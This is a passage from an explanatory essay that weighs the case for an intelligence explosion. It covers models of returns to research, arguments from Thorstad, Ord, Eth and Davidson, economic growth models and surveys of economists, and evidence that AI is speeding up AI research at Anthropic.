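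In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes two criticisms of this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that proportionality would last through many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Both criticisms seem right, and one example could hardly support a claim about what always happens. More recent versions of the argument rely on measurements of how much progress a given amount of research has produced.

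### A model of the closed loop

Most of these measurements use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of a technology and E is research effort, then

rate of improvement of A = δ · A^φ · E^λ

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. It is one if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less than one if they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone and the rest are harder.

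While people do the research, E grows at its own pace whatever happens to A. The technology then settles into steady growth at r times the growth rate of effort, where

r = λ / (1 − φ)

is the returns to research, which came to about five for chips.

The same r can have a very different effect once AI does all the research. Effort is then the number of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI that runs on them. If A stands for that efficiency, then E = C · A. With a fixed number of chips, the equation becomes

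rate of improvement of A = constant · A^(φ + λ)

Progress runs away if λ + φ is greater than one, which is the same condition as r being greater than one. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. Together, all the doublings take 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + …, or about 3.4, times as long as the first. If φ is −0.5 instead, each doubling needs 2.83 times as much research as the last and takes 1.41 times as long. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

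| φ | r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 0 | 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 75 months |

Whether r is slightly above or slightly below one makes little difference in the first year. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about eight months with an r of 1.1 and about 14 months with an r of 0.9. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that the extra researchers would initially achieve a doubling in a month or two. They calculate that even with an r of 0.7, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down. They think the capacity of the leading AI systems has been growing at roughly this rate, including growth from extra chips.

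Ord objects that the model treats progress as continuous. In practice, developers have to finish building a system before it can help design the next one. If every round takes at least three months, there are at most four rounds in a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A true singularity requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

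Eth and Davidson think the rounds could keep getting shorter, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to save time. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still allow a tenfold larger training run. Ord thinks the rounds are very unlikely to keep shortening all the way to zero. He expects the growth rate to climb from its present, human-driven level to a much higher machine-driven one, stay there for a while, and then fall as AI approaches some limit.

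This is a good argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against very rapid change. If each round took a month and doubled efficiency, AI would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. If efficiency doubled every six months, AI would become four times as efficient in that time.

### Software, chips and factories

AI could contribute to its own improvement through feedback loops in software, chip design and physical production. In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to train and run AI on existing chips. In the chip loop, they design better chips, which manufacturers then have to produce. In the production loop, AI and robots build the factories, power stations and machines needed to make more chips and robots.

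These loops run at different speeds. Ord estimates that an AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, while developing a better way to train one takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops outside software may need five to twenty years to take effect, while a software loop might need months.

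The slower chip loop may have the higher returns. Eth and Davidson cite earlier estimates by Davidson that put r at about seven for computing hardware over its history and about five for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though they think both may be somewhat too high. A high r means that each doubling would take less time than the last, but the first could still be slow because it requires building a factory.

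The production loop can make growth accelerate even if r is far below one, because it adds machines as well as ideas. In a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, AI and other machines do all the work, and doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 2^β. Growth accelerates if r + β is greater than one. For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. Doubling every machine, including the AI workers, would then have to raise output by at least 60%. If a second set of factories produced as much as the first, output would rise by 100%.

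The loops can also strengthen one another. Better software helps to design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and the extra output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. This shows that a loop too weak to cause explosive growth by itself could still contribute to it. The six-year result depends on a simplified model and on the assumption that AI can take over software research completely.

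### How large is r for AI software?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software has improved with how fast research on it has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers its best data to be those on Stockfish, a leading chess program whose developers publish their work. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% range runs from about 0.54 to 1.12.

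The other estimates are based on much less evidence. For each of four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, along with two rougher figures for comparison.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
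| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI's four weaker software estimates are all above one, but none significantly so. The range for image recognition, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. Some also measure the wrong thing. The loop requires AI that takes less compute to run, but the image-recognition estimate measures savings in training compute, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures savings in data. Epoch AI concludes that r could well be above one, but that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion in software alone.

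Eth and Davidson are more confident. They argue that these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, as well as those that let models do new things rather than the same things more efficiently. Each of these might double r, so their best guess is between one and four. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical improvements came while researchers had more computing to experiment with every year. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they change the answer as much as the data do. The final range extends well above and below the threshold of one.

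Much of the disagreement is about the effect of a fixed number of chips. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used before might spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and thinking. If it is below one, the shortage of chips limits progress however many AI researchers there are, and the loop dies out.

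Even an elasticity of exactly one could stop the explosion. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, treats computing as about two-thirds of the input to AI research and thinking as the other third. If AI multiplies only the thinking, the effective r falls to about a third of its value, below one.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models that had used less than a thousandth as much computing. This reply is reasonable for improvements that work at every scale, but some ideas may prove useful only in the largest models. Researchers could test this directly, for instance by giving teams randomly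 chosen amounts of computing and comparing their progress, as the forum post proposes.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that progress would keep accelerating. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are cleverer and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields grew more slowly than before. Thorstad argues that machines would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make whoever does the research.

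He is right that replacing people with machines would not make the remaining discoveries easier, but r already accounts for their growing difficulty. In the example where r is two, progress per researcher falls by 29% with every doubling of efficiency, yet overall progress still accelerates because the number of researchers doubles. Falling research productivity would prevent this acceleration only if it fell faster than the workforce grew.

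Thorstad also cites Moore's law, which shows the difference. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold. If each doubling had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown about two-million-fold, far more than was needed to offset the growing difficulty.

The objection is stronger against claims about how long the acceleration could last. Estimates of r come from a few decades of research, but Thorstad's opponents predict what would happen far outside that range. Chalmers considered machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Even a mild decline in returns could become very large over so many rounds of improvement. Thorstad therefore asks for much stronger evidence than a trend that has held so far.

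Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, since there must be a best possible AI for any given set of chips. They see no reason for this limit to be only slightly above human ability. Humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the maximum. They also expect the first AI able to do all AI research to have used far more computing in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room to make training more efficient. These are good reasons to expect progress beyond the human level, but we can't tell from them how far it would go. Good's prediction requires much less than a machine as far above us as we are above mice, so Thorstad's argument is weaker against Good than against Chalmers.

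### What is supposed to explode?

Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines could have it, but he asks what a large increase in it would mean. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites research finding that exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing to grow much faster than exponentially.

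Ord replies that whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings, and that the same problem affects any general measure of AI progress. This weakens both Thorstad's evidence and Chalmers's argument, because "10% more intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed scale.

A quantity can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. If its accuracy rises from 99.9% to 100%, this time becomes infinite, although the machine is only slightly better.

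The closed-loop model doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because A measures how much work the AI does per unit of computing. But the model therefore describes only what Ord calls a "labour explosion", a rapidly growing amount of research at a fixed level of ability. Ord thinks this may be a lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. However, unlimited computing might not make AI good at everything. Much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance could level off on tasks where no such check exists.

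A labour explosion could produce the rapid progress that Good predicted in medicine and other fields. But it would not by itself produce the superhuman minds that Vinge thought would make the future unforeseeable, unless being fast and numerous counts as superhuman.

### A difference of degree?

People have always used tools to make better tools. Smiths made hammers with hammers, programmers write new programming software with older versions, and engineers design computers on computers. None of this caused an explosion. One view is that AI is the next tool in this series and should have a similar effect. Some AI researchers also doubt that any loop of tools improving tools could run away. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent it.

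It is true that the share of research that machines do can rise gradually, with no sharp line between a tool and a researcher. But the effect of that share is far from gradual. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. In general, if machines do a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of

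1 / (1 − s)

AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could do all of the work of research. If machines do a share s of that work, they can make research at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. At 99%, that is a hundred times as fast, and at 100% the formula no longer gives any limit. Hammers and design software left the share well below 100%, so better tools could speed up research only so much.

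AI may also raise s much faster than earlier tools did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. The standard model includes only efficiency, which the paper calls implausible for AI research. Better AI does more work on the tasks it can already do and also takes over new ones. A faster computer ran the same design software more quickly, but engineers still had to write new software before it could do a new kind of task.

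Thorstad's bottleneck argument remains a serious problem for the closed loop, because the loop can't run by itself until s, the share of the work that machines can do, reaches one or very nearly one. If 1% of the work still needed people, perhaps because only they could judge which results mattered, AI research could become up to a hundred times as fast, but better AI would not speed it up further until machines could also do that 1%.

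## How explosive could AI-driven growth be, and what would limit it?

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether AI could raise that rate tenfold, to 30% a year. The world economy would then double every two to three years and be about 14 times as large after a decade. Davidson called this explosive growth and tentatively gave it a 30% chance this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

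Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same threshold. They call growth explosive in a year when world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, so a rebound after a war or disaster does not count. They put the odds of explosive growth at about even. This differs more from Davidson's 30% probability than it seems to, because Davidson assumes that the AI arrives, while their estimate allows for the chance that it does not.

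Other economists expect far smaller gains. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with an estimate of 0.7 points. Much of this disagreement is about how many kinds of work AI can take over and how much the remaining work would limit overall growth.

### Workers that a company can copy

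AI could cause explosive growth even without producing better ideas. If companies could buy AI workers for every kind of job, not only research, a shortage of people would no longer make each extra machine add less output than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model that has no technological progress at all. Output is

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, human and digital, K is all other capital, and A stays constant. They assume that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which puts the hardware for one digital worker at about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, investing 20% of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. Western countries have saved that much in the past.

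But the result also relies on digital workers needing very little equipment. Growth in the model is fastest when 70% of investment goes to digital workers and 30% to everything else, which leaves each digital worker with about $6,400 of buildings, vehicles and tools, compared with about $420,000 for an American worker. The formula lets companies make up for missing equipment by adding workers. If each digital worker needed as much equipment as an American does, the same investment would produce growth of only about 7% a year before allowing for wear and tear, which is more than twice the recent rate but far from explosive.

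In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that once machines can do every essential task, growth will rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. Their estimate assumes that energy and other hardware keep pace with the chips and that nothing else runs short.

The same copying could speed up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, predict that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that people walk on the Moon in 1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

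Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing available to run AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year. They argue that these two AI trends together would let the number of AIs doing research grow 25-fold a year.

By a rough calculation, if human research effort grows by 4% a year, people will do about 1,260 times as much research over the next century as they do in a year now. AI research effort that started equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year would reach that total in under three years, or in under five if it grew only fivefold a year. If technology depends on cumulative research effort, those few years would bring a century of technological progress. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid progress even if AI doesn't improve itself and companies soon stop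 adding computing power.

The calculation counts only thinking, but a laboratory also needs equipment, materials and time. If a century of progress arrived in ten years and raised incomes as much as a normal century does, US income per person would grow by about 22% a year.

### A model with obstacles

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model tests whether growth could still explode when some tasks hold back others. In the model, investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research. More computing lets AI automate a larger share of human tasks, and chips not used for training run the digital workers that do them. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more computing. In the model's announcement, *GATE* (2025), growth reaches 2 to 20 times its recent rate during automation.

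Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe how early the acceleration comes. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year at somewhere between 50 and 70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles:

- people who lose their work to AI cannot move to other tasks
- investors think there is an even chance that automation will never get past 30% of tasks
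- AI developers receive only part of the value of their research, so they do too little of it

When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew in their best years. It still became explosive at around full automation.

The model's default version has already overestimated AI investment. In it, the world spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output, but actual spending on AI chips and data centres is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. The default version also projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. Epoch AI does not treat the model's results as its own forecasts.

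Some reasons for this excess are clear. GATE lets AI without a body replace people at every task, including physical work that would need robots. It also assumes that one planner makes all investment decisions and, unless the user adds uncertainty, knows in advance how much computing each stage of automation will take. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, also lists omissions that make the model too cautious. The most important is that the model leaves out any speedup AI might bring to research outside AI. The model is therefore more useful for showing how strongly output might respond to automation than for predicting when this would happen.

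### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also models AI that automates both production and research, but it finds much slower growth because its tasks hold one another back more. The paper calls these tasks "weak links", meaning essential tasks that limit output however cheap the other tasks become. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. Its rubber seals failed in the cold in 1986, and the shuttle was lost no matter how well its other parts worked.

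In their model, people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so an unlimited amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s), the same formula that gives the limit for partly automated research. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so Jones tells audiences that infinite free software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which reduces the gain to slightly under 1%.

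The table shows how many times larger output would become at different values of σ.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With a σ of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger, because the economy would still need people for everything else. This result is very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti base their value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find an elasticity below one. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6 between the tasks that people do, which would raise the gain in the formula to about 87%. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where AI can do most cognitive work.

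These gains happen only once, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take. A gain of 87% in three and a half years is growth of nearly 20% a year, close to GATE's figure for 30% of tasks. A gain of 19% over ten years adds less than two percentage points a year. Differences in σ and the speed of automation could therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between the two models. Erdil and Besiroglu list a short burst of automation as one possible cause of explosive growth, though they note that the surge might be temporary.

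### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Very cheap software would also take over tasks that people do now, an important effect that the software example leaves out. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from this kind of automation. By their estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. The machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

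They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. The old tasks would have become so cheap that businesses spent almost nothing on them, so making them cheaper still would have added little to productivity. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42%.

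The figure of 87% depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears. The lost growth also varies with σ, from at least 57% when σ is 0.1 to at least 134% when σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

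So the general conclusion is better supported than the number, and it fits the economy's weak response to cheap computing.

### Two futures for AI

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the past pattern of automation across private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the results from their March 2026 version.

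| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later on | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
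| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Both futures contain a loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of it pays for more research. Φ measures how strong this loop is in the long run. If it is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one and the population grows at a rate n, growth settles at

Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

Assuming that the population grows by 1% a year and Φ is 0.95, economic growth would eventually reach 19% a year, even if past patterns continue. Weak links delay this so much that growth is still only 2.5% in 2075.

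When Φ is this close to one, small changes to the assumptions can affect whether growth explodes. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40, and calculated that income would become infinite in about 178 years. In March, they used a σ of 0.3, and income in the same scenario no longer became infinite. But the forecast for the next few decades changed much less. Output in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above trend in the March version.

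Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes. If people always have to do some of them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower future, these two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we could not use economic data before then to tell which one we were on.

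The faster future already doesn't match the present, because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, much higher than US growth has been. Jones and Tonetti treat the two futures as extremes and expect something in between. Even in the faster one, growth stays below 10% a year until about 2040, which is slow compared with the predicted intelligence explosion.

### Is the model too slow?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, and each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In practice, bottlenecks attract inventors. If electricians were holding back the economy, their wages would rise, and so would the reward for building a robot electrician.

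Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also leaves out the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Jones and Tonetti's assumptions imply returns to research, r, of about a third for the whole economy, well below most estimates for AI software. Coey suggests separating ideas about AI from other ideas and adding digital workers as an input that companies can accumulate. He has not built such a model, and he accepts the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model. But his criticisms do show that the slow pace they predict is partly an assumption, since Jones and Tonetti assume that automation will continue at its past pace.

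Peter McCluskey, on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and extend a historical pattern in which machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Under that pattern, people would keep a shrinking share of the tasks for a long time. McCluskey thinks AI broke the pattern about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect.

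Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks because adding another essential task to a weak-link model can lower output. McCluskey's point still holds, because the assumption that matters most is how quickly machines take over the tasks already in the model.

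McCluskey and the economists disagree mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti say people may keep doing some work for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. McCluskey expects general-purpose robots by about 2030, and thinks AI will then outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. His evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress at cognitive work, with some early results on robot dexterity, which is thin support for such an early date. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a vehicle finished the US Defense Department's desert race in 2005.

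McCluskey also argues that some of these tasks don't matter, because an economy can build more robots and power stations without professional sport. This is true of industrial output, but if people keep paying for human teachers and nurses while manufactured goods become nearly free, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity rises slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it would hold down measured growth even while factories multiplied.

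### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can be very fast while adoption still depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. As with the electric motor, companies may have to reorganise their work before they see most of the benefit.

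"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable. Test scores provide little such evidence. For example, passing a bar exam doesn't show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, which consists mostly of other tasks.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against a sudden jump in output across the whole economy. The argument is weaker if AI becomes able to work like a remote employee, because companies already know how to hire people and would have less to reorganise. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from older ones. Only a few companies have to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop a loop of AI improving AI software until that loop needed more chips and power.

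Governments could slow adoption deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more credible obstacles to explosive growth, but doubt that restrictions would last, because countries would have to cooperate for a long time despite strong incentives to defect, while training a given AI system became steadily cheaper.

### Energy, materials and experiments

Even an economy run entirely by machines would need energy, metals and land. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Growiec and Prettner list the electricity grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation among the constraints that could slow AI's growth, though they think enough investment could overcome some of these.

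Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments from physical limits rarely include numbers. A rough calculation suggests that explosive growth could last for a decade or more before waste heat became a serious problem, but could not last a century on Earth. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 30% a year, after about sixteen years this heat would equal 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the climate noticeably. By then the economy would be about 60 times as large, or larger if it had become more efficient.

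The time needed to build things is a tighter limit in the near term. Output can't grow by 30% a year unless AI and robots shorten the many years it takes to plan and build power stations and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power shortages and other constraints stopped them. The GATE paper cites research on another limit. Data take time to move between chips, so beyond a certain size of training run, adding more chips would not help much.

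Experiments also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology far more than particle physics or drug development. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. If AI did everything else instantly, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. Researchers could run many more trials at once, so the number of new drugs might still rise enormously. But where each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra researchers can't shorten the sequence unless they can skip steps, for example by using reliable simulations. A century of progress in a decade is therefore much more plausible in some fields than in others, and the slow fields could hold back the rest.

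### What economists and forecasters expect

For its 2026 working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year. The paper gives the usual government and business forecasts as 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

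On average, the economists surveyed gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario included AI that could complete five-day programming tasks and run research laboratories with some supervision. In their written explanations, the economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips as limits on growth. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10% because none ever has, but no past economy had workers it could copy, so that record is weak evidence here.

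The survey also asked about a rapid scenario in which AI outperforms every software engineer by 2030, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do every task in an autonomous factory. Economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, and the working paper reports around 4% for experts. The economists were 80% confident that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%, so the top of their range was less than a quarter of Davidson's threshold.

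The 3.5% forecast is hard to reconcile with most of the growth models. Machines in the rapid scenario can do nearly all cognitive and industrial work, and growth in GATE passes 30% a year well before that point. The forecast makes sense only if the remaining weak links limit growth severely or adoption takes decades. Some economists also said that war, social collapse or people leaving work in large numbers could reduce output.

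The working paper finds that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Many of these economists expect growth to stay below 5% even if AI can do almost everything, so better AI would not settle the dispute by itself.

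## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. The outside researchers who measured this thought most of the gain came from using AI to do the research. Good's prediction depends on this kind of feedback, so progress in AI research is a more direct test of it than economic growth. But AI can speed up its own development considerably without starting a runaway loop. Researchers also disagree about how much of the present acceleration AI caused.

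### Faster progress on tests

Developers measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once models can solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures:

- the ECI
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
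- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another was a line that could change slope once. A third was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all other models. The other five curves, including a hyperbola, bent upwards.

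Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted them to the early data, compared their predictions with the scores from the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of straight lines forecast best. In that fit, reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each measure several of the upward-bending curves also did well, so the data are not enough to single out the hyperbola or any other curve. A single speed-up in 2024, followed by steady progress, explains the scores at least as well as a rate that keeps rising.

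This acceleration is weak evidence for Good's loop, because people could have produced it by themselves. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation for each answer, and neither change required AI to do research.

The gains may also be narrower than the scores suggest. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for those conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a speed-up there.

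*METR Time Horizons*, a separate analysis of one of these measures, finds that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At that rate they double in under four months instead of about seven. The analysis predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of developers' computing. Developers could quickly multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning while the amount was small, but a large amount can't grow much faster than their total computing does.

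### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public test scores do not measure how much AI contributes inside a company. Anthropic therefore invited METR to examine its internal data, which METR did from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

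The researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, measures of how efficient Anthropic's training had become, and surveys of its employees. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases where it thought the material was too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main published estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

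Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

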